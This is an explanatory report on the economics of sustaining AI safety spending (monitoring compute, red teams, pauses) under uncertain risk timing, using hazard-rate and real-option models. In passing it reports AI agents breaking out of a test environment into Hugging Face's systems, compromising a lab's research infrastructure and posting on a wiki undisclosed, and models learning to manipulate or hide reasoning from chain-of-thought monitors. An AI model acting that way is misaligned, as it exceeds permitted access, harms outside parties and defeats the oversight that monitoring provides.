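# Sustaining costly AI safety measures when the timing of the risk is uncertain

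## Why is it hard to keep paying for safety when the danger has no date?

AI safety measures are steps that developers and governments take to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either through human misuse or by acting against their makers' intentions. Some are one-off repairs, but others require money, staff or computing power for as long as they stay in place, and they guard against events that nobody can date. Flood defenses and vaccine stockpiles present the same difficulty. A city or ministry pays every year for protection it may not need for decades, and in most years somebody would rather spend the money on something else. In AI, the decision to maintain these measures falls mainly on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, and on the governments that want to test or restrain those models.

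OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced an acute form of this problem in September 2026. Demand for its newly released model, GPT-6 Astra, was so high that the company stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription. It was short of compute, the chips and running time that labs use to train, study and serve AI models, even though its supply had grown 9.5-fold since 2023, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In the same week, the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

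OpenAI was already using some of its scarce chips for safety work. Over the summer it had expanded the system that monitors its models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, which is the compute used to run trained models. Customers will not pay for this, a spokesperson said in a statement published in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the system covers, so outsiders cannot calculate the total overhead.

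Researchers also compete with customers for chips. Google has sold so much of its AI hardware capacity to outside customers that its own model teams wait in line for the rest, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. When a safety rule frees chips, other work uses them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analyzed fell by 59.2% in the following week, while other models' allocation rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Buying more hardware has not ended the competition. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios predicted that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fall short of demand.

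A lab that uses chips for safety work has to decide every quarter whether to continue. With more chips, the sales team could serve customers it is now turning away, and the researchers could run specific experiments next week. But the safety team can only point to a danger that may arrive next month or in twenty years.

### What the precautions cost, and when

A precaution's running cost is what it costs to maintain in each period, whether or not the danger appears. For OpenAI's monitoring, this is mainly the extra fifth of computing. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time, such as 1% a month, that the harmful event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Multiplying the monthly hazard rate by the harm the precaution would prevent gives a rough estimate of what a month of protection is worth.

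Lead time is how long it takes to build or rebuild a precaution before it protects anyone. For example, on July 20 OpenAI shut down a software service that its training runs relied on, after finding that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had compromised its research infrastructure. Four weeks later, on August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved to the hardened environment, even though OpenAI was a rich company responding to an emergency on systems it already owned.

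A trigger is the observable condition that should set off a promised action. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whatever the company's plans for release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cyberattack skills, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. Triggers are often worded in a way that would let a lab wait for proof and act later.

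Three common precautions affect a lab's budget in different ways. One is reserved safety compute, a share or amount of compute that a lab sets aside for safety work. In 2023, OpenAI promised to set aside a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. A lab that does this gives up whatever else it could have done with the chips, such as selling more subscriptions or running more capability research (work that makes models more able). It gives up almost nothing when it has spare chips, but a great deal when business is so good that it is turning customers away.

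A standing red team is a permanent group that attacks or tests its own side's systems to find weaknesses. Its cost is mostly salaries, so it is steady, and it is small compared with the cost of chips. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office whose duties include testing AI models. That is about 1/8,000 of the investment that Axios expected from the cloud companies. Labs may not keep paying for red teams mostly through salaries for long, though. OpenAI is investing in using its own models to run continuous simulated attacks on its research environment, which would replace part of a red team's salary cost with additional demand for compute.

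A conditional pause is a promise to stop or delay training or release if a stated condition is met. While the trigger is far off, the developer has to do little beyond running the tests that show how far off it is. The rest of the burden is delay, which arrives all at once, when the model is at its most valuable. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. That summer it also halted some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on hold.

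Fist and colleagues suggest a cheaper design. If automated AI research passes a danger threshold, labs would move people and chips from the riskiest work to safety research, or to spreading the abilities that models already have, so the chips would still earn something. The Astra figures partly support this idea, since computing power did move within a week. But it moved to other models, and OpenAI did not say how much of it went to safety.

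### Three kinds of uncertain timing

How much a lab should spend on safety measures depends on how the risk is spread over time, and that spread can be quite different from case to case even when nobody knows when the harm would occur.

Some events are about equally likely in any year. An outsider's theft of a lab's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, might be an example, as long as the thieves' skill and the weights' value stay the same. If the chance of a theft is 2% this year, it will still be 2% in the eleventh year, even after ten years without a theft. The budget for guarding against such a danger should therefore stay level and have no end date. A conditional pause is of little use here, because nothing observable changes beforehand to trigger it.

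Other dangers become more likely as models become more capable, and frontier labs write about these most. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects the risks to keep growing while one of the company's main safeguards gets weaker. That safeguard is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which other software reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Models now mix that reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, they are getting better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. So a lab that spends the same amount each year buys less protection against a larger danger. A lack of incidents with last year's models is also weak evidence that next year's will be safe. For these dangers, safety spending has to rise with capability, and it has to rise ahead of it by at least the lead time.

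Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them. If he is right, some capability research lowers the hazard, so a lab cannot count every chip taken from the safety team as a loss to safety.

Some harms may also have begun already without anyone noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to sources in a Reuters report that Fist and colleagues link to. Another group of OpenAI's agents spent two months posting on a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The public learned of this only in September, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. OpenAI had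 monitoring before the summer, but it says this did not cover every run in which models used tools.

When a harm has already begun but nobody has noticed it, money should go first to detection, meaning logs, monitors and people who read them. It should be spent now rather than saved for a later response. A promise to pause once a certain condition is met also fails, because the condition has already been met without anyone noticing.

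A lab can rarely be sure which of these situations it is in, because a year without incidents is consistent with all of them. Some wrong guesses do more harm than others. If a lab keeps funding level while the danger grows, the funding looks adequate for years and then falls short when the danger is greatest.

### How far the forecasts disagree

Better forecasts would help, especially for dangers that grow with capability. The milestone lab leaders discuss most is the automation of AI research, because progress might speed up a good deal afterwards. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier lab Anthropic, reprinted it. According to the statement, the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict.

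The dates AI company leaders give for automating AI research cluster around 2028. Fist and colleagues collect several of them. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its interim goal, an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress toward the 2028 date. That date is a company target as much as a prediction. The researcher OpenAI describes would also still work under human supervision, which is less than full automation, defined by Fist and colleagues as AI systems running the entire research process. A simple model from METR, an organization that evaluates AI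 systems, projects that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May, gives much later dates. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. But the question covered a much broader milestone, a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A lab could automate its own research without reaching this milestone, using a system that is bad at legal work, too expensive to sell and used only inside the lab. The 2028 and 2050 forecasts could therefore both be right.

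The panel's dates are also conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If that happens, experts put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% gives, very roughly, a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe earlier rounds of the same survey. The vast majority of forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a wide spread would remain even if the experts settled their disagreements.

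A third milestone falls between the other two in how widely its dates range. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the forecasters gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Those figures assume that development moves as fast as technically feasible, so they don't account for any pause.

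Forecasts also change, sometimes within months. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known forecasters of AI progress, pushed their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. A lab that tied its safety budget to their estimates would have cut it in 2025 and spent 2026 rebuilding it. The institute's panel has underestimated the pace of progress on at least one near-term measure, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By May 8, before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

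When estimates are spread this widely, the median date is a poor guide to how much to spend. If a precaution takes two years to build, the relevant figure is the chance that the danger arrives within about two years, and two people who share a median of 2050 can differ widely on that chance.

### Visible costs and invisible successes

Even if a lab had the odds exactly right, its safety team would struggle to defend the spending, because the spending shows up every month and a success looks like nothing happening. OpenAI can state its monitoring overhead as a percentage and count the days of delay, but it has no comparable figure for any break-ins it prevented. After a quiet month, the precaution may have stopped something, there may have been nothing to stop, or something may have gone wrong unseen, and the month's accounts look the same in each case. Red teams and monitors are easier to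 defend than most precautions because they produce a list of flaws and alarms, but fixing a flaw doesn't prove that a disaster was avoided.

Failures are far easier to see than successes. Before July 2026, OpenAI already had reasons to monitor all its tool-using training runs, but it extended its monitoring to them only after the break-in at Hugging Face. If a company starts paying for a safety measure because of an incident, continued funding depends on people remembering that incident. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's slowdown looked genuine, but said its length would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

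The people who want the chips back are sometimes right. Months also pass without incident when a precaution guards against a danger that never existed, and some harms of caution are as hard to see as its benefits. Nobody can name the patients who would have been treated sooner if research had gone faster, for example. Fist and colleagues allow for this possibility, and for the near term they favor measures that would be worth having even if the risks of automated research turn out to be small. Reserved compute and long pauses seldom pass that test at a lab that is short of chips, so somebody has to argue every quarter that the risk is likely enough to justify them, against people who can show what the lab has already lost to the delay.

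## How much is a precaution worth in each year that nothing happens?

Multiplying the hazard rate by the harm prevented gives only a rough value for a precaution. A lab also has to estimate how much of the hazard the precaution removes before it can compare that value with a running cost.

### The yearly rule

If the yearly hazard rate is h, a precaution that removes a fraction e of the hazard lowers the chance of the event in a given year from about h to about (1 − e) × h. If the event would cause a loss L, the precaution lowers the expected loss by about e × h × L a year, and it is worth keeping if its yearly running cost is below that.

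Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year, the precaution removes a quarter of it, and the event would cost $1 trillion. The precaution lowers the yearly chance from 2% to 1.5%, and half a percent of $1 trillion is $5 billion. It is worth that much in every year it runs, including the years when nothing happens, which will be most of them. At 2% a year, there is an 82% chance that a decade passes without the event, so a lab that sensibly spends $4 billion a year will probably have spent $40 billion by the end of the decade without seeing a disaster.

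The rule is more useful when solved for the hazard rate. A precaution that costs C a year breaks even when the hazard rate is C / (e × L). With the same e and L, a budget of $1 billion a year breaks even at a hazard rate of 0.4% a year. The lab then only has to judge whether the hazard rate is above or below 0.4%, without knowing the exact rate.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a lab could lose at most $100 billion, because it would then be bankrupt and the public would bear the rest, the same $1 billion breaks even for the lab only if the risk is 4% a year. If the true risk is 2%, the lab would cut the precaution and the public would want to keep it. *Climate change policy in a growing economy under catastrophic risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 2007) models the same problem in climate policy. Firms and households in the model take the risk of catastrophe into account but ignore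 their own small contribution to it, so emissions rise to the highest profitable level. The paper proposes a tax on emissions, set according to how much they raise the hazard.

For pandemics, researchers have estimated the yearly risk and some of the losses. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used records going back to 1600 to estimate that an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 now has about a 1.7% chance of occurring each year, or once in 59 years. BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a research summary from the University of Chicago, puts the output lost to Covid by 2024 at nearly $14 trillion. On those figures, a precaution that cut the yearly risk by a quarter would be worth about $59 billion a year, before counting any deaths.

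Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) evaluated a program that would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards so that the world could make enough vaccine for 70% of its population within six months of a new virus emerging. The program would reduce the losses from a pandemic rather than its probability, but its expected yearly benefit is still the probability multiplied by the loss prevented. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the expected losses from future pandemics at over $700 billion a year. With 4% interest on the initial $60 billion, the program would cost about $7.4 billion a year, so it would break even by preventing about 1% of those losses.

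Risk also accumulates while a precaution is being built. If the hazard rate h is constant, the chance that the event comes within a lead time of T years is 1 − exp(−hT). At a hazard rate of 2% a year, this is 3.9% for a lead time of two years and 9.5% for five years. A lab that drops a precaution for a year and then needs two years to rebuild it is exposed for three years, with a 5.8% chance that the event comes in that time.

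### What quiet years teach

If the hazard rate is known and constant, a run of years in which nothing happens is no reason to cut precautions. In practice the rate is unknown, and a run of quiet years is some evidence that it is low. People also cut precautions after quiet years for psychological reasons, but part of the cut may be justified by this evidence.

Counting past events is a bad way to work out how much a precaution is worth. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) uses four years of records to estimate how often power sources on electricity grids suddenly disconnect. If it only counted failures, a source with none on record would get a rate of zero and drop out of the risk calculation, however large the source was. The usual remedy is to start with a range of plausible rates and update it as the years pass. If the starting range follows a Gamma(a, b) distribution, a standard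 curve for an unknown rate, the expected rate after n events in T years is (a + n) / (b + T).

With a Gamma(1, 20) prior, the expected rate starts at 1/20, or 5% a year, roughly as if the lab had already watched for 20 years and seen one event. After ten quiet years it falls to 1/30, or 3.3%. The most the lab should pay for a given precaution therefore also falls by a third, from $12.5 billion a year to $8.3 billion if e is one quarter and L is $1 trillion. A precaution that costs $5 billion a year is worth keeping in full until 30 quiet years have passed. If the event happens once in the first ten years, the expected rate rises to 2/30, or 6.7%.

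Even that reduction is often too large, because a quiet year doesn't always count as a full year of evidence. If the precaution was running throughout and removed a quarter of the hazard, ten quiet years provide as much evidence about the unprotected rate as seven and a half quiet years without it. Ten quiet years count as five if half of all events would go unnoticed, and as one if the next models will be ten times as dangerous as the ones the lab has been watching.

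| What the lab believes | Expected yearly rate after ten quiet years | Reduction in the most it should pay |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is known to be 5% | 5% | None |
| The rate is constant but unknown | 3.3% | 33% |
| Unknown, and the precaution removed a quarter of the hazard throughout | 3.6% | 27% |
| Unknown, and half of all events go unnoticed | 4% | 20% |
| Unknown, and the next models are ten times as dangerous as the past ones | 4.8% for the next models | 5% of what it would have paid to guard the next models |

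The last row fits frontier labs best. In that case, years without an incident justify almost no cut in safety spending, and a budget set for older models still has to rise.

All these figures depend on the starting guess, because ten quiet years show very little on their own. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of computing in space, uses the standard approximation that after E years with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/E. Ten quiet years therefore rule out only rates above about 30% a year. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below 2% would take 150 years without a failure, or one year without a failure across 150 similar systems. Neither is practical for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of labs and they change their models every few months.

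### Two older theories of catastrophe

Environmental economists studied hazards that depend on human choices long before anyone applied that work to AI, and they had two ideas of how a catastrophe starts.

One possibility is that a catastrophe strikes at random, with odds that depend on how far the dangerous process has gone. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) studies a society that gains from consumption but pollutes as it consumes. The risk of an irreversible collapse never falls as pollution builds up. With this kind of hazard, holding pollution steady doesn't make the society safe, because the collapse can still come next year.

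The other idea is a hidden tipping point. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assumed that some level of atmospheric pollution sets off the disaster and that nobody knows which level. The danger comes from rising to new levels, and a level already reached without disaster is safe to stay at. They found that this uncertainty creates a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to stay at the current level, with emissions only matching natural removal. Planners who ignored the risk would instead head toward a single best level from wherever they started.

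The two theories support different budget cuts. If AI risk works as it does in Clarke and Reed's theory, a lab that stops at its present capability must go on paying for monitoring as long as the model runs. If there is a hidden tipping point, a lab can cut its protection against crossing it once it stops advancing, but its safe record isn't much reassurance if it continues. Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be at any of ten steps in capability. The chance of hitting it at the first step is one in ten. After five safe steps, the chance at the next one is one in five, because only five places are left. Quiet years would then be a reason to spend more on precautions for the next step.

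A catastrophe that might end everything also changes how much the future counts. In their review *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, Tsur and Zemel (2012) show that the hazard rate is added to the discount rate, the rate at which planners mark down later benefits. If nobody can affect the hazard, this favors using resources up now, since there may be no later. But if people can lower the hazard, they also have a reason for restraint, and which effect is stronger depends on how much the hazard responds to what they do.

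Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this work to AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). He separates the danger of running a model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the danger that comes with each move to a stronger model. His numbers follow a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. The group judges the chance of catastrophe over those months to be 75%, much higher than the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers.

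His scenario shows how misleading a record without incidents can be. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so there is about a 71% chance that the first 15 months pass safely, even though the overall chance of catastrophe is 75%. A lab that got through those months would have a clean record but face a 65% chance of catastrophe in the next three. By the end, the hazard is 1.2 a month, which is high enough that the yearly rule must be applied with care. Removing a quarter of that hazard lowers the chance of catastrophe within a month by about 11 percentage points. Simple multiplication gives 30 points because it ignores how likely the event still is with the precaution in place.

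Gan also treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge that lowers every later hazard. In his scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The yearly rule fits monitoring well, since monitoring protects only while it is running, but it undervalues research with lasting results because it includes only the first year's benefit.

### Jones's estimate for AI

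*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate the whole budget. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones claims only that a rich country will accept large economic losses to avoid death on that scale, not that 4% was the right amount to give up.

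He then values a life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. He counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley also argue, without appealing to future generations, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes.

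That figure is the value of removing the whole risk, which money may not be able to do. Jones therefore built a model in which a typical person faces a single extinction risk at the end of a period, usually ten years, and chooses what share of income to spend on lowering it. Spending reduces the risk quickly at first, then more slowly, down to a floor. In the main case, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, cutting the risk to 0.75%, as Jones notes in later slides.

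In the main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and rises to 29.5% if people care about one future generation the size of today's. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for the other numbers. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In about 65% of them it was at least 1% of GDP, the figure he has defended publicly. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put that figure at more than $310 billion a year and said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

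The larger shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a person, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person at $10 million a life. The first dollars do better than the last, but even they return only about 40 cents each. The cause seems to be that the model counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. If so, the simulations have the same flaw. When all ten years of cost are counted, spending as effective as Jones assumes is worth its cost once the risk reaches about 2.5%, which is above his cautious 1% and below the 5% median he cites from a survey of AI researchers.

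A smaller budget can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. In the slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". It would cost each American about $290 a year, or $2,900 over a decade. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.97%. Whether it would achieve even that depends on its effectiveness, which Jones had to guess.

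### Can guesses support a budget?

Economists who replied to Jones mostly accepted the logic and questioned the inputs. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised Jones's paper for tackling a problem with so little data, but listed reasons to distrust the survey behind its risk figures, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. He also asked what happens if people don't know the odds well enough to average over them. One approach is to plan for the worst plausible case.

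Planning for the worst case doesn't settle whether to spend on a precaution, because a high hazard rate would justify spending more, while a precaution that does nothing would justify spending nothing. A better way to deal with an uncertain hazard rate is to calculate the break-even rate, above which the precaution is worth its cost. Two people who put the hazard at 1% and 10% a year disagree tenfold, but they should both support a precaution that breaks even at 0.4%. If the break-even rate falls between their estimates, they at least know that their disagreement about the hazard affects the decision, and they can ask whether to wait for better information.

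The size of the loss is also open to dispute. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier looked at what the United States pays to avoid extinction. She estimated that about $3 billion of asteroid defense had cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. This implies a value of around $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the figure Jones would use. At that value, spending $100 billion a year against AI risk would have to cut a 1% risk to about 0.6% to be worthwhile. But the low spending may only show that governments underspend on asteroid defense. Chevalier calls Jones's main conclusion hard to dispute, and she suggests that spending is low because countries leave the bill to each other and voters can't easily judge very small risks. She expects both problems to be worse for AI.

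Effectiveness is the least well supported of the three numbers. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) noted that people in the field often accuse each other of making the danger worse. If they are sometimes right, e can be negative, in which case more money does more harm. For certain precautions, such as monitoring, a lab can stage attacks on its own systems and count how many its monitors catch, which gives at least an upper limit on how much of that kind of hazard the monitors remove. It has no similar test for research meant to protect models that don't exist yet, so a budget for that research rests much more on trust.

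Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is worth too much. If he is right, the cost in the rule should be the value of the delayed AI, which could be far more than $100 billion a year. His argument is strongest against long pauses. Monitoring and red teams cost much less than stopping, so their break-even rates are lower and they can be worth paying for even if a pause is not.

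There are also limits on how fast extra money can make safety work grow. Gan assumes that a lab normally gives 5% of its compute to safety research and that half of its learning about safety needs no dedicated compute. Giving safety research all the lab's compute, 20 times the usual share, then speeds up learning only 2.74 times. Going from 5% to 20% speeds it up 1.5 times, so the first 15 percentage points add about twice as much learning per point as the next 80. These figures are assumptions, but returns that shrink in this way are a good reason to apply the yearly rule to each addition to the budget separately, because a budget can be worthwhile on average even if the last billion achieves almost nothing.

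The same limits would prevent a government from spending Jones's sums well at short notice. His $100 billion is about 1,200 times the yearly minimum that Fist and colleagues recommend for the US government's AI testing office, and no office grows that much in a year. A government that accepted his argument would have to start with a far smaller budget and raise it as it trained people and found projects that worked. It would also have a strong reason to keep its existing teams, because the first dollars buy the most protection and a disbanded team takes time to rebuild.

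## When does it pay to wait, and when to keep a capability ready?

Many choices about AI are hard to reverse, but the yearly rule treats each year as a separate choice, as if a lab could always restore a precaution it had dropped. A lab that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but it can't get them back once it does. Economists call the ability to take a costly step later, without any obligation to take it, a real option. The option is worth having if the step is hard to undo and its owner expects to learn more before deciding.

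### What the ability to wait is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied land that a society can't return to its natural state once it has built there. Suppose the expected profit from building is slightly higher than the expected value of the wilderness. Comparing averages favors building, but the society may learn in ten years that the wilderness was worth far more than anyone thought. It couldn't then restore the land if it had built there, whereas it could still build on land it had left alone. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner should therefore assign some extra value to preservation, even without any particular dislike of risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The OECD describes this extra value as the value of what a decision maker learns by putting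 off an irreversible commitment.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that opens a copper mine today gives up the chance to see next year's copper price before deciding. Losing that chance is part of the mine's cost, so a mine that barely covers its other costs isn't yet worth opening.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example. A government can spend $2 billion to end a source of pollution for good. The expected benefit in today's money is $2.5 billion, so acting now is worth $500 million. In ten years, the government will learn whether the damage is half as bad as expected or one and a half times as bad, with equal odds. If it waits, it will spend the money only in the bad case, when the benefit from then on is $3.75 billion and the net gain is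 $1.75 billion. Because the bad case has a 50% chance, the expected gain is half that, or $587 million after discounting for ten years at 4%. Waiting is therefore worth $87 million more than acting now, even though acting now is also profitable and waiting allows ten more years of damage.

The advantage of waiting grows if the damage is equally likely to be zero or twice what the government expects. The average is the same, but a government that acts now has a 50% chance of spending $2 billion on a harmless problem, which waiting lets it avoid. People who want to hold off on AI regulation until the evidence improves are making this argument, whether or not they put it in these terms.

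### Costs that can't be recovered and harm that can't be undone

Small changes to the same example can reverse the answer. The table gives the value of each choice in millions of dollars, calculated from Pindyck's figures.

| Case | Act now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 587 |
| Damage is either zero or twice the expected level | 500 | 1,005 |
| Pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2% | 1,000 | 838 |
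| The government can recover 90% of its spending after ten years | 684 | 587 |

When pollution lingers, each year of delay does longer-lasting damage, so the government should act at once. It should also act at once if it can get back more than about 75% of what it spends, because it can then correct its mistake if the problem turns out to be mild.

Spending that can't be recovered is a reason to wait, but harm that can't be repaired is a reason to act. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models a government that can act at any time while the damage per ton of pollution drifts up and down at random. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act once the damage reaches $16 per ton per year. The best threshold is $32 if yearly volatility is 20%, and almost $60 if it is 40%. It equals the ordinary threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where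 γ falls toward 1 as volatility rises. At 20% volatility γ is 2, which doubles the threshold.

Pindyck concludes that in his framework more uncertainty always means more delay. (*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later found an error in his solution for quadratic environmental costs but confirmed the linear case, the source of these thresholds.) The conclusion depends on his assumption that none of the policy's cost can be recovered, which he says may be extreme. In his model, a short delay also adds only a little more pollution. The model excludes the outcome that people worried about AI catastrophe fear most, a single bad year that makes all later action useless.

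Most AI precautions differ from Pindyck's policy on both counts. A lab that reserves compute for safety loses this quarter's use of the chips but can put them to other work next quarter, and monitoring is similar. Since the lab isn't committing itself to years of spending, it gains little by waiting, and the harm it might prevent, such as the theft of a model's weights, could be permanent. A ban on advanced AI enforced by a new international agency would be closer to Pindyck's policy. Governments would find it hard to dismantle, so they have more reason to learn more before adopting it. A conditional pause falls between these cases, because a lab can't recover the lost weeks but can end the pause at any time.

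The choice is also rarely all or nothing. In another version of Pindyck's 2001 example, the government can choose how much pollution to cut, and each further ton costs more than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million. If it costs $1,000, cutting 61% of the pollution now is better than waiting by $76 million. Uncertainty about the size of a danger is therefore a poor reason to delay the cheapest precautions, even when it justifies delaying the expensive ones.

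Waiting only helps if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the planner decided. That assumption is questionable for AI, because labs learn a lot about dangerous behavior by building and testing models, so a lab that stopped building might learn more slowly. But a lab that continues may learn about a danger by causing an accident. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that when the choice is between developing fully and not at all, the option value can't be larger than the value of the information. Someone who proposes waiting for better evidence about AI should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and what they would do differently once they had it. The evidence also has to arrive early enough for the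 precaution to be built. A lab that waits may also lose its chance if a rival moves first.

### Paying to stay ready

A precaution that a lab keeps running is an option too. The lab pays the running cost as a premium, and in return it can respond at once when something goes wrong. The option is worth more the longer it would take to assemble a team to respond. If the lab could do that in an afternoon, it would have no reason to pay the premium.

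Suppose a lab is thinking of disbanding a team that investigates signs of dangerous behavior in its models. Serious warnings come once every ten years on average. If one comes after the lab has disbanded the team, the lab will have to spend $60 million on rebuilding it. During the rebuilding, there is a 5% chance of a harm costing $10 billion that the old team would have prevented. Each warning costs an unprepared lab an average of $60 million plus 5% of $10 billion, or $560 million. That averages $56 million a year, so the lab should keep the team as long as its annual cost is lower. The interest rate doesn't affect the answer if the lab would keep the rebuilt team afterwards, because disbanding then only saves the running cost until the next warning.

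| Change to the example | Most the lab should pay each year |
|---|---|
| None | $56 million |
| A warning every 50 years | $11 million |
| A warning every 5 years | $112 million |
| Rebuilding costs nothing | $50 million |
| Rebuilding costs $120 million | $62 million |
| 1% chance of harm while rebuilding | $16 million |
| 10% chance of harm while rebuilding | $106 million |
| The harm would cost $1 billion | $11 million |
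| The harm would cost $100 billion | $506 million |
| The old team would prevent only half of the harm | $31 million |

Rebuilding costs account for only $6 million of the $56 million, and the rest is the value of not being exposed while a new team gets ready. A manager who compared the team's budget only with the cost of hiring it again would therefore disband any team that cost more than $6 million a year. If the 5% chance reflects a year of rebuilding, the team is worth about $31 million a year when rebuilding takes six months and about $104 million when it takes two years.

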